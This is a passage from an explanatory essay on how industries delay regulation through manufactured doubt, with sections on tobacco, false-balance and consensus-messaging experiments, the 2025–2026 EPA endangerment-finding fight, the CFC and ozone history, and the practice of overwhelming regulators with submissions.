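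Tobacco companies and their allies tried to stop the work of Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who studied the industry's political influence. In 1994 an anonymous source sent Glantz thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal papers. The company sued the university to get them back and lost. In 1995 members of Congress tried to end Glantz's grant from the National Cancer Institute, but the grant survived. In 1997 a group calling itself Californians for Scientific Integrity sued the university, alleging misconduct in Glantz's research on smoking bans and restaurant revenue, and a court dismissed the case. Glantz and Anne Landman later used industry documents to write an account of these attempts, and argued that such attacks also discourage other scientists from doing research that might provoke one. That is plausible, though nobody can count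 the studies that scientists decided not to do.

None of the main charges against the three held up. All three also had employers or colleagues who defended them, which a junior researcher might not have had.

### How readers respond to dissent

Survey researchers have found that people who see scientists as divided support less action on climate change. Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011) reported this link in an American survey, in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions*, and McCright (2013) generally confirmed it with a nationally representative survey from March 2012. McCright also found that political orientation influences how much agreement people perceive, so the link could run partly the other way, with opponents of regulation preferring to believe that the experts disagree.

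Experiments avoid this problem by controlling what people read. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of how far scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Even a small sceptical minority reduced support for addressing it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, and Aklin and Urpelainen infer that the public assumes very high consensus by default. That inference fits poorly with the surveys Cook and colleagues cite, in which Americans put agreement among climate scientists at only 57–67%. Another explanation is that any mention of a debate prompts doubt.

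Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether comments from both sides mislead readers even when they have the full count of expert opinions. In one experiment, participants saw a table showing how many critics had given a film good, mixed or bad reviews. Some also read one favourable and one unfavourable comment, and knew that Koehler had picked one from each side. The comments added no information about how many critics held each view, but participants who read them distinguished less clearly between films on which critics agreed and films on which they were split.

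Koehler found the same with panels of economists. Participants who read the paired comments were less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues with a strong consensus. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that readers of the comments were about a third less likely to see a consensus. One reason may be that people are bad at allowing for how someone selected the evidence. In an older experiment, people who watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard generalised to other guards, even when they knew the interviewer had chosen an unusually cruel one.

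Koehler's participants had no stake in the films, so party loyalty cannot explain the result. Koehler asked them only what the experts thought, so the experiments do not show that the participants changed their own opinions.

### Stating the consensus and warning people

Some news organisations, including the BBC, have responded with "weight of evidence" reporting, in which the reporter quotes both sides and says where most experts stand. Koehler's results suggest that this only partly corrects the impression that experts are divided. In three experiments, Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views about climate change lowered people's estimates of the consensus, even when presented with the mainstream view and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. But readers gave contrarians less weight when the consensus was clearly stated, according to Northwestern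 University (2022), where Rapp works.

Cook and colleagues compared a statement of the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates. They randomly assigned 714 Americans to five groups, four of which read a mock news article that presented mainstream climate scientists and then contrarians with other explanations for the warming. Before the article, some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Others read a warning about how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public. This kind of warning is called inoculation, because it exposes people to a weakened form of the trick before they meet the real thing.

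| What the group read | Average estimate of agreement among climate scientists | Average support for climate policy |
|---|---|---|
| No balanced article | 68.9% | 3.55 |
| Balanced article | 63.5% | 3.50 |
| Consensus statement, then article | 86.1% | 3.70 |
| Warning, then article | 70.0% | 3.53 |
| Both, then article | 83.9% | 3.61 |

The balanced article lowered the estimate of agreement by 5.4 points, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). It had no significant effect on anything else, including support for policy. The warning returned the estimate to its level without the article, and the consensus statement raised it well above that. But no group read the consensus statement without the article, so the experiment cannot show how much the article still lowered the estimates of people who had read the statement.

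In a second experiment, Cook and colleagues used misinformation that openly attacked the consensus by citing a large group of supposed experts. Strong supporters of free markets became less accepting of human-caused warming, while people with little enthusiasm for free markets became more accepting of it. Warning people in advance about fake experts neutralised the misinformation. Such warnings are useful to anyone who knows which tactic to expect, but a campaign can change its tactics.

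The largest test of consensus statements, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), showed 10,527 people recruited online either a control message, the 97% figure, or that figure plus the statement that 88% of climate experts regard climate change as a crisis. Beforehand, participants put the level of agreement at about 85% on average, and 72% underestimated it.

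The 97% message substantially raised participants' estimates of the scientific consensus, by 0.47 standard deviations. Its other effects were much smaller: 0.06 on belief that the climate is changing, 0.10 on belief that humans are the cause, 0.05 on worry and 0.02 on support for public action. The Bayes factor for support for action was 0.62, meaning the data were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect on support as if it had one. This is weak evidence either way. Adding the 88% figure to the message had no further effect.

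These participants were younger and better educated than the public (68% had a degree), and they read the message only once. Even so, correcting what people think scientists believe evidently does little to change what they want governments to do. Policy support shifted by only about 4% as much as perceived consensus did. If false balance also affects policy support by changing perceived consensus, the article in Cook and colleagues' first experiment would have moved policy support by about a hundredth of a standard deviation, far too little to detect in a few hundred people.

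Critics had already raised this problem. *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* disputes the theory that perceiving a consensus leads people to change their other climate beliefs. It cites experiments by other researchers in which consensus messages changed neither beliefs nor support for policy. In one, the message backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. The 27-country test found no backfire. People on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others, mostly because they had started further from the truth.

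Aklin and Urpelainen's result is harder to reconcile with these findings. Perhaps a first mention of dissent does damage that a later statement of consensus cannot undo, but neither team tested that.

Another way to respond to a few dissenters is to have outsiders check their claims without knowing the subject. *Economists and statisticians reject contrarian claims about the climate*, on the site Shaping Tomorrow's World, describes such a test. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues relabelled climate data as invented economic or population figures, then asked economists and statisticians whether typical contrarian claims about the data were accurate. The experts judged the claims misleading and incompatible with the data. Officials could run such tests themselves, and a dissenter cannot easily accuse judges of bias about climate when they don't know the data is about climate.

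### The Energy Department's report

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a review of climate science by five researchers: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had chosen them and called them the Climate Working Group. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the damage was smaller than most economists and scientists believed and that aggressive emissions cuts might do more harm than good. They had been known for years as critics of mainstream climate science, unlike the recruits the oil industry wanted in 1998. Their dissent may well be sincere, but the panel made the field look divided because the department invited nobody from the majority.

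On the same day, the EPA relied on the working group's draft in proposing to repeal its endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding is the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars, and its wording descends from the clause about endangering health that the D.C. Circuit interpreted in the leaded fuel case.

More than 85 climate scientists replied in September 2025 with a review of over 400 pages, accusing the five of using data selectively and misrepresenting other people's papers. The same month, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published its own assessment, concluding that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence of harm was now "beyond scientific dispute". The department disbanded the group, and a federal district court ruled that the department had broken transparency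 law.

The EPA repealed the finding in February 2026 anyway. By then it no longer claimed to rely on the report. It argued mainly that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicle emissions for their effect on the global climate, and also that regulating them would be futile. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes a court motion in which states, cities and environmental groups complain that the EPA changed its futility analysis between the proposal and the final rule. They call the working group "a cherry-picked group of climate skeptics" and say the new analysis used methods and data that the agency had not disclosed. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, thinks this complaint is trivial.

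The replies and the court ruling had probably made the report a liability. Within about two months they had ended the impression that experts were divided, but they could not stop the repeal, which no longer depended on that impression. The futility argument relies on each source of emissions being too small to matter alone. Judge Wright had rejected similar reasoning about lead from petrol, which he compared to the fifteenth sleeping pill.

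### The lawsuits

The first challenge reached the D.C. Circuit on 18 February 2026. Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) reports that on 22 April the court set deadlines for procedural motions and said it would deal with those before scheduling arguments on the substance. The challengers asked the court to suspend the repeal. Chemnick's *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (2026) reports that environmental and health groups sued in June over the procedure the EPA had followed. On 29 July the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that the agency could redo part of its analysis. In mid-August, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a site that disputes mainstream climate science, complained that the court had still not decided the procedural motions or scheduled the main arguments.

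Menton suspects the challengers of stalling until a new president can reverse the repeal in 2029. But a slow case also hurts the challengers, because the repeal stays in effect while they wait.

On 14 September 2026 the EPA went on to repeal the 2024 carbon limits for power plants and proposed removing all their remaining greenhouse gas standards (Jones 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*). By early October, states, cities and health groups were challenging the repeal in court, and the public could comment on the proposal until 2 November.

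The Supreme Court case *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* began when the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies Suncor and ExxonMobil for compensation for the local costs of climate change. Fortune (2026) describes it as one of several lawsuits alleging that the companies deceived the public about how fossil fuels contribute to warming. Colorado's highest court let the case proceed, reasoning that Boulder was seeking damages, not trying to regulate emissions. The companies appealed.

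Ballotpedia's *Suncor Energy Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* lists the two questions before the justices: whether federal law rules out state-law claims for injuries from interstate and international emissions, and whether the Supreme Court has jurisdiction to hear the case at this stage. Neither question is about whether the companies deceived anyone.

Eight justices heard the arguments on 5 October 2026, without Samuel Alito. In *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, Ford (2026) thought they were divided over how to decide the case, which was still pending in early December. A four-to-four tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place but would not bind other states. The Center for Climate Integrity, which supports such suits, points out that the other climate lawsuits will continue if the justices find that they lack jurisdiction.

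Columbia Law School (2026) counts more than 30 pending cases that the decision could affect. A win for the companies could end many of them before any court examines the evidence of deception. The public obtained the tobacco companies' papers through lawsuits, so a win would also close off one way of finding out what oil companies knew and planned. Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to shield fossil fuel companies from climate suits, which could have the same effect.

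### Cost, party and collective action

Governments might have been slow to cut emissions even if every voter had known that scientists agreed. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy throughout this period, and replacing them costs far more than replacing an additive in petrol. Each country also pays for its own cuts, while most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a country could spend 10 to prevent damage of 40 worldwide, 15% of it within its own borders. The world would gain 30 overall, but the country would spend 10 to save itself 6, so its officials could be certain about the science and still refuse to act unless other countries did too.

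American politicians behaved in line with this explanation. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and senators could vote that way without doubting the science. Industry groups then spent about $13 million on advertisements against the Kyoto Protocol with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". They evidently thought cost and fairness would persuade people at least as well as doubt.

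Party loyalty explains part of the delay too. In 2009 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap emissions, with only eight Republicans in favour. But 44 Democrats voted against it, many from districts that depended on coal or heavy industry, which suggests that cost caused disagreement within parties as well as between them. The Senate never voted on the bill. The large American climate law of 2022 subsidised clean energy instead of capping emissions, and passed without a single Republican vote.

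The experiments are consistent with this, since correcting people's beliefs about how much scientists agree barely changed their support for action. But they tested only one brief message, so they cannot show how decades of apparent division affected party platforms or which laws legislators proposed.

Doubt is also more effective against an expensive remedy. In the earlier example, restricting the product cost 10, and it took contrary evidence of about 291 to 1 to stop the agency that minimised expected loss. If restriction had cost 60, the agency's threshold would have been 0.6 and about 22 to 1 would have been enough. A company that exaggerates the expense therefore needs to create less doubt.

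## Asking to wait for more research: ozone

From 1974 to 1986, the companies that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) asked governments to wait for better science before restricting the gases. CFCs stayed on sale while governments waited, so the companies did not need to convince anyone that the gases were harmless. The request was hard to refuse because waiting for more research is sometimes the right decision.

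### When waiting pays

Some decisions are hard to undo. A planner who clears a forest this year cannot get it back next year if biologists find that it held something valuable. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will undervalue keeping the forest. The economist Claude Henry made the same argument that year.

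OECD's *Quasi-option value* works through a case of this kind, in which a forest can be kept or cleared next year. Clearing it yields 140. Keeping it yields 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. If the two are equally likely, a planner who promises today to keep the forest forever gets 190 on average, while one who waits a year and then takes the better option gets 230. The extra 40 comes from what the planner learns during that year.

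Restricting a product can also be hard to undo, because a manufacturer that scraps its factory does not get the money back. Suppose that a restriction costs 10. There is a 0.2 chance that the product does harm of 10 a year for ten years, and otherwise it does none. The expected harm without a restriction is 20, so restricting the product today is better than never restricting it.

The agency could also wait a year, during which the product does 2 of harm on average (0.2 × 10). Let q be the chance that the year's research settles the question. If it does, the agency restricts the product only if it is harmful, which costs 2 on average. If it does not, the agency restricts the product at a cost of 10, because the expected harm over the remaining nine years is 18. Waiting therefore costs 2 + 2q + 10(1 − q), or 12 − 8q, which is less than 10 when q is above 0.25.

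### Promising an early answer

A manufacturer can exploit this calculation by exaggerating q, the chance that next year's research will settle the question. If it persuades officials that q is 0.8, waiting seems to cost 5.6, a little over half the cost of restricting the product now. If q is really 0.1, waiting costs 11.2, which is more than restricting now. The officials put the chance of harm at 0.2 in both cases, so the manufacturer doesn't have to say anything false about the product. It only has to be optimistic about the research, and few officials can check that optimism in advance.

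The same promise can persuade an agency to wait again the next year. If the research settles nothing and credence stays at 0.2, another promise of 0.8 makes the expected loss from waiting appear to be 5.6, against 10 for restricting. After five such years, the expected harm still to come is only 10, so a restriction no longer saves anything on average. If q is really 0.1, there is a 59% chance that the question is still open by then. An agency that kept waiting until it had an answer or the ten years were over would lose about 14.3 on average, compared with 10 if it restricted the product at the start.

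Officials can protect themselves by recording each promise that another year of research will settle the question. If each year had a 0.8 chance of settling it, three years would pass without an answer less than 1% of the time.

The example also assumes that the harm stops as soon as the agency acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied pollution that may do permanent damage. An authority that controls the pollution can lift the controls if it later learns that the pollution was harmless, but if it does nothing, it can't repair damage that turns out to be permanent. The prospect of learning then strengthens the case for acting early. Fisher and Hanemann also let knowledge arrive gradually, instead of making the usual assumption that one period of research answers everything.

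CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so each year's sales keep doing harm long after a ban. If a year's delay did 30 units of harm instead of 10, the loss from waiting would be 16 − 8q, and waiting would be justified only if q were above 0.75.

### The hypothesis and the pledge

Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind tetraethyl lead, also led the General Motors team that developed CFCs. CFCs do not burn, poison people or react with other substances, and by the 1970s manufacturers were using them to clean electronics and make foam. DuPont made more than half of the American supply.

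The British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air. Molina and Rowland asked what this buildup would do, and concluded in 1974 that a single chlorine atom from the gases could destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* reports that they expected continued releases to destroy between 7% and 13% of the ozone layer.

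On 30 June 1975 DuPont advertised in The New York Times that it would stop making the gases if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Like Kehoe's similar offer about leaded petrol, the advertisement did not say what evidence would count as reputable or who would judge it. Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a campaign document, says that two weeks later a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish".

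According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont and other chemical companies gave university scientists $3–5 million to test the theory. Meanwhile, DuPont told Congress and the regulators that they could safely wait two or three years for the results. It also warned that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

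In 1975 a task force from thirteen federal agencies proposed that uses releasing the two main CFCs should end within about two and a half years unless new evidence contradicted a major part of the theory (Schulz, 1975, *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*). The plan left time for more research, but the restriction would go ahead if that research settled nothing. The industry replied that CFCs should be presumed innocent until proven guilty.

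The task force argued for treating slow-acting hazards differently from faulty cars or bad food because the public does not see the danger in time to demand protection, and the people who enjoy the product may not be the people it harms. By the time anyone can measure the effects, much harm may already be unavoidable, and it will continue for years after the exposure stops. The task force still wanted "reasonable assurance" that the effects would occur, and warned against reacting to poorly supported hypotheses.

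Schulz criticised the plan for making the agencies wait for a National Academy of Sciences study before they started writing rules. He doubted that the study was worth waiting for because, like the task force's own, it would only review existing research. He suspected that the wait was a compromise between agencies that wanted to act and agencies that wanted proof.

### The Academy's two years

The Academy's reports, published in September 1976, made the strongest case for waiting in the dispute. Its scientists estimated that continued releases at the 1973 rate would destroy between 2% and 20% of the ozone, most likely about 7%. They calculated that if the world halved its releases in 1979 instead of 1977, the ozone loss at any later date would change by no more than a sixth of one percentage point. The delay would cause perhaps fewer than five extra deaths a year, more than a century later.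 They also expected measurements already under way to reduce the uncertainty considerably.

The committee therefore accepted a delay in regulation, but only until the data were good enough, and for no more than two years. Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation* quotes the committee's chairman, the statistician John Tukey, contrasting this with the industry, which wanted to wait two years whatever happened.

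Federal agencies began work within a month. This did not contradict the Academy, because writing a regulation also takes time. The EPA explained in its December 1976 *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* that it could expect to have final rules within the two years only if it started immediately. The agencies worked on the rules while the research continued, and they could have stopped if the theory had failed.

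Many buyers had not waited for more research. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other companies followed, and Oregon banned CFC spray cans. Federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in March 1978, and the ban began to take effect that October. Releases from sprays had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978). Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up because pumps and other propellants were available. Hydrocarbon propellants were cheaper than CFCs but flammable.

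### "There was time"

Restricting CFCs in refrigerators, foam and electronics was harder. In April 1980 Blum announced for the EPA that the United States would propose holding its CFC production at the 1979 level (*Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, 1980). The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA to propose a curb on anti-ozone chemicals* reports that the agency considered large cuts the only acceptable long-term answer and wanted the cap to give it time to persuade other countries.

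DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of companies that made or used CFCs, to resist the cap. The EPA made no further progress for several years. Public interest had faded after the spray-can ban, the Reagan administration was unsympathetic to more regulation, and estimates of ozone loss kept changing.

| Year of estimate | Ozone loss if releases continued |
|---|---|
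| 1974 (Molina and Rowland) | 7–13% |
| 1976 (National Academy of Sciences) | 2–20%, most likely about 7% |
| 1979 (National Academy of Sciences) | about 16% |
| 1982–83 (National Academy of Sciences) | 2–4% |

Eight years of research had greatly improved the models but had not settled how much ozone the world would lose. Each revision reflected better knowledge of the chemistry, and scientists were honest about the changes. But anyone told in 1975 that two or three years would be enough now had good reason to put q much lower.

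Direct measurement could not have settled the question. In 1979 DuPont correctly said that "no ozone depletion has ever been detected". But the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that past releases had destroyed only about 0.5% of the ozone by 1976, while natural fluctuations could be 5% in either direction. Scientists would have detected nothing whether or not the theory was right, so the lack of detected depletion should barely have changed officials' confidence in the theory.

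DuPont also stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s. It had spent about $70 million on them in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. DuPont said customers would not buy more expensive chemicals while CFCs were available, which was probably correct. But a delay is more useful if someone uses it to make the eventual restriction less expensive. From then on, DuPont was asking for time to study the harm while doing little to prepare in case the research confirmed it.

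In September 1986, DuPont explained that it had "reasoned that there was time" to do the research without harm to anyone, because ozone depletion was supposed to be gradual and the company had expected answers fairly soon. It pointed out that world production had stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983. That weakened the case for acting quickly, but production had stayed down partly because of the spray-can ban, which the industry had opposed.

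In the same statement DuPont reversed its conclusion. It said that production had returned to the levels of the mid-1970s and that resolving the main uncertainties "could take decades", so it would be prudent to limit emissions worldwide while scientists continued to work. DuPont still said that there was no immediate danger, and it had become no more certain about the chemistry, but it no longer expected an early answer, which corresponds to a lower q in the calculation 12 − 8q.

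### The hole over Antarctica

In 1985 British scientists published balloon measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica showing that ozone in the southern spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, recounts in his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), that the British group had hesitated to publish because the figures seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellites had missed the collapse because programmers had set their computers to reject readings so far below what the models predicted.

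Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone, but ozone collapsed once the concentration passed about two parts per billion. The Academy had estimated the harm from a two-year delay using models in which ozone declined smoothly, with no threshold. Its small estimate was therefore uncertain, and nobody had included that uncertainty in the calculation. An agency can allow for this by considering how much harm a delay would do if the models were badly wrong, as well as on the best estimate.

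The ozone hole did not prove that CFCs were responsible. Benedick testified that during the negotiations most scientists regarded it as an anomaly, since it did not fit the theory and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements showed no statistically significant loss over the middle latitudes, and the few readings of ultraviolet light at the ground had gone down. But a "hole" alarmed the public and politicians in a way that a forecast of gradual decline had not. Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger, even if not a scientific one.

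The law also made it easier to act without proof. In 1977 Congress had allowed the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and thereby endanger health. Lee Thomas, who ran the agency, told a congressional subcommittee in March 1987 that the recent growth in CFC production was "absolutely" unacceptable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *EPA Decision Near on Curbs Against Ozone Depletion*. American production of the two main CFCs had risen 14% and 24% in a year.

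### The Montreal Protocol

The Alliance, which by then represented about 500 companies, accepted international limits in September 1986, three months before formal negotiations began. European governments remained opposed. Benedick's delegation once found an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC manufacturer. Some members of Reagan's administration tried to weaken the American position and argued that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The ridicule that followed helped Benedick's side, and Reagan personally confirmed the position in favour of strong controls.

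Twenty-four countries signed the protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987. They agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. They would also freeze their use of three halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries that used little could delay for ten years. Members would stop importing the listed gases from countries that stayed out, so companies could not easily escape the limits by moving production.

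Several features dealt directly with the problem of waiting:

- Panels of independent experts would review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years.
- Two-thirds of the members, if they accounted for at least half of consumption, could change the cuts for gases already on the list, and the change would bind everyone without a new treaty.
- The final cut, to 50%, would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the members, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

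Under this last rule, unresolved doubt could no longer keep production at its existing level. A manufacturer that wanted to block the final cut would have to persuade most of the world's governments to vote against it. Further research could still change the outcome.

The first cuts were modest. EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85% reduction would stop chlorine accumulating in the stratosphere, so a 50% cut would have slowed the accumulation without ending it. Falkner calls the 1987 agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution. But a modest first step can be sensible if some uses are much easier to give up than others. In 1976, antiperspirants, deodorants and hair products accounted for over half of worldwide releases of the gases, while home refrigeration accounted for less than 1%.

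Suppose that in the earlier example the agency can end the easier half of the product's uses for 2 and the harder half for 8. It ends the easier half now, waits a year, and then ends the harder half unless research has cleared the product. The expected cost is 2 for the first step, 1 for the harm during the year, and either 1.6 if research settles the question or 8 if it does not, for a total of 11 − 6.4q.

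| Chance that a year settles the question | Restrict everything now | Wait a year | End the easy half now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 10 | 9.4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

Ending the easy half is the best choice for any q between about 0.16 and 0.63, and close to the best otherwise. Officials who choose it lose little by believing an exaggerated q, so a manufacturer has less to gain from exaggerating. The protocol worked roughly this way, although its members could choose which uses to cut first.

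### Phase-out

About two weeks after the signing, scientists flying through the Antarctic hole reported high levels of chlorine and the deepest seasonal loss so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the populated northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3% since 1969, and by up to 6% in winter. The models behind the treaty had predicted no loss for at least twenty years. The panel also established that CFCs and halons had caused the hole.

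On 4 March, eleven days before the panel reported, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than a week after the report, DuPont's management accepted its own scientists' advice to stop making CFCs. One of those scientists, Mack McFarland, had been the only industry member of the panel. The decision came more than two years before governments agreed on a phase-out, and McFarland (2007) told Congress that the company had acted on the scientific consensus.

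The members of the protocol used the expert reviews as they had planned. They agreed in London in 1990 to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90. Technology helped as much as atmospheric science did. The electronics industry had insisted that it could not clean circuit boards without CFC-113, but several companies found other ways within a few years. World consumption of the solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

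### Did science win, or did DuPont?

Benedick calls science the indispensable element in the treaty's success. Maxwell and Briscoe think that explanation leaves out money. CFCs had become a poor business. The spray-can ban had left American factories with spare capacity, and inflation-adjusted prices did not rise for more than a decade. The substitutes were difficult to make, so only a few large companies could compete, and DuPont expected to sell them at five to ten times the price of CFCs. Buyers would complain little, because the gas was a tiny part of a refrigerator's cost, but nobody would pay the higher price while CFCs were legal. Maxwell and Briscoe call the resulting alliance with environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy".

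DuPont's executives denied this. One testified that nobody had discussed the financial consequences during the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but it proves little, since the company had settled its commercial direction two years earlier. Joseph Glas, who ran its CFC division, spoke elsewhere of "a tremendous market potential" once regulation removed most of a $3 billion market. Some observers thought the motive was expiring CFC patents, but DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part.

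The timing is hard to explain by profit alone. DuPont knew by 1980 that usable alternatives to CFCs existed for some applications, and its CFC business was already weak. If the prospect of selling substitutes had been enough, it should have welcomed the cap the EPA proposed that year, but it organised the opposition.

By 1986 the ozone hole had also appeared, CFC use was growing again, and American regulation looked likely. A cap on American production alone would have helped European rivals, and American manufacturers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the spray-can ban. But a treaty was now possible, and it would bind the Europeans too. DuPont's interests therefore explain why it preferred a treaty to a national law, but it faced that choice only because scientists and regulators had made some kind of restriction likely.

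Falkner also rejects a purely economic explanation. CFC manufacturers fought regulation for more than ten years and never got an outcome that fully suited them. CFCs made up only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987. The electronics companies that abandoned CFC-113 did not buy DuPont's replacement, Congress imposed a windfall tax, and the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments restricted some of the substitutes. In Falkner's account, companies had the most influence over the speed of the phase-out, because governments depended on them to say what was technically possible. An earlier end to production looked feasible after DuPont and the German manufacturer Hoechst committed to one.

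We can't rerun the negotiations with a hostile DuPont to test either explanation, but the European manufacturers provide a partial comparison. They stood to gain from the same substitutes, yet some opposed the treaty until the end, and governments signed it anyway with a 50% cut. This suggests that governments could have agreed on some treaty without industry's support, but probably could not have moved so quickly to a complete phase-out.

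Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that climate policy would have the same advantages. Cutting carbon dioxide concentrates the costs in particular industries and spreads the benefits widely, whereas the costs of replacing CFCs were spread thinly across many users and the profits went to a few manufacturers. These incentives affected DuPont's use of doubt. Once it had committed to substitutes, it stopped emphasising the uncertainties of ozone science and began to stress the risk of delay. In 1991 its executives showed the head of the EPA new Arctic measurements and urged a faster timetable, and President Bush brought the American deadline forward from 2000 to the end of 1995.

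## Submitting more evidence than anyone can check

DuPont's requests to wait depended on evidence that nobody had collected yet. A company can also cause delay by sending officials more evidence than they have time to check, because an objection usually takes far less work to make than to check. Anyone can write in a minute that a study ignored its subjects' incomes. Finding out whether that is true and whether it matters means reading the study and its appendices and perhaps reanalysing the data.

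Suppose a company pays a consultant to write 200 objections to a proposed rule. At an hour each, they take five weeks. If an official needs two days to check and answer each objection, the replies take 400 working days, which is most of a year for two people. All 200 objections may be worthless and leave the officials' credence unchanged. But if the officials are 97% sure that the product does 10 units of harm a year, each year they delay the rule to write replies causes an expected 9.7 units of harm.

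Officials who could use their own judgement might check a random sample. If 28 of the 200 objections had merit, a sample of 20 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time, so finding 20 worthless objections would be a good reason to stop. If officials are required to answer every objection, they cannot stop there. The requirement has a sensible purpose, since one of the 180 unread objections may be right and important, but it also lets a company delay a decision without persuading anyone.

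The law professor Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how this happens in the United States. An agency must by law consider everything it receives while writing a rule, and the sender does none of the work of reading it. Courts limit the length of appeal briefs, but agencies have no such limits. A participant therefore only needs to wear its opponents down, which can work even on officials who are determined to resist. Public interest groups with little money drop out as the material piles up, so the agency loses the people most likely to point out the weak arguments. Wagner adds that this can happen without intent, because a company that sends everything it has in case the dispute later goes to court burdens the agency as much as one that wants to overwhelm it.

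### Plain cigarette packs in Britain

In 2012 the British government spent four months asking for views on plain cigarette packs, which would have large picture warnings and the brand name in a standard form, but no logos. The Department of Health had already commissioned a systematic review of 37 studies, which found strong evidence that plain packs would make cigarettes less appealing and health warnings more effective. Under a policy called Better Regulation, officials also had to ask affected businesses for their views on the government's main assumptions and data. British American Tobacco had pressed for such procedures because it expected them to make health laws harder to pass.

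Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues (2014), in *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, examined the industry's replies. Four companies sent 1,521 pages. An experienced full-time researcher needed 26 working days to analyse 105 pages, or about four a day. At that rate, analysing half of the companies' pages would take 190 working days, or eight and a half months. The department had also received more than 2,000 other substantial responses.

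The estimate probably overstates the government's task, because the researcher was coding the text line by line for a study. Ten officials could also have shared the work and finished in a month. But they would have needed training in several research methods and would have had to check the companies' claims against the original sources, which Ulucanlar and colleagues found slow.

The companies used three groups of practices:

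- **Misleading quotation.** Japan Tobacco International reported that the government's review had found the overall pattern of findings "mixed". The rest of the sentence says that the findings tended to support a deterrent effect on smoking.
- **Imitation of scientific critique.** The companies' experts rejected studies because none had observed plain packs changing how people actually smoke. No study could have observed that until a country introduced them, and Australia, the first to do so, began only in December 2012.
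- **Promoting some evidence and leaving out other evidence.** The companies cited research on how parents and friends influence smoking, but none of the industry's own research on packaging. Internal documents show that the industry had studied how a pack's design changes what smokers think of the taste and the risk.

An official with the review open could have spotted the shortened quotation in a minute. Seeing the flaws in the experts' criticism required some knowledge of research methods, and noticing the missing studies required knowledge of documents from old American lawsuits. Ulucanlar and colleagues found 41 misleading uses of sources in the 41 pages they checked from the main submissions of British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International. The researchers work in tobacco control and were judging their opponents, but anyone can check those quotations against the originals.

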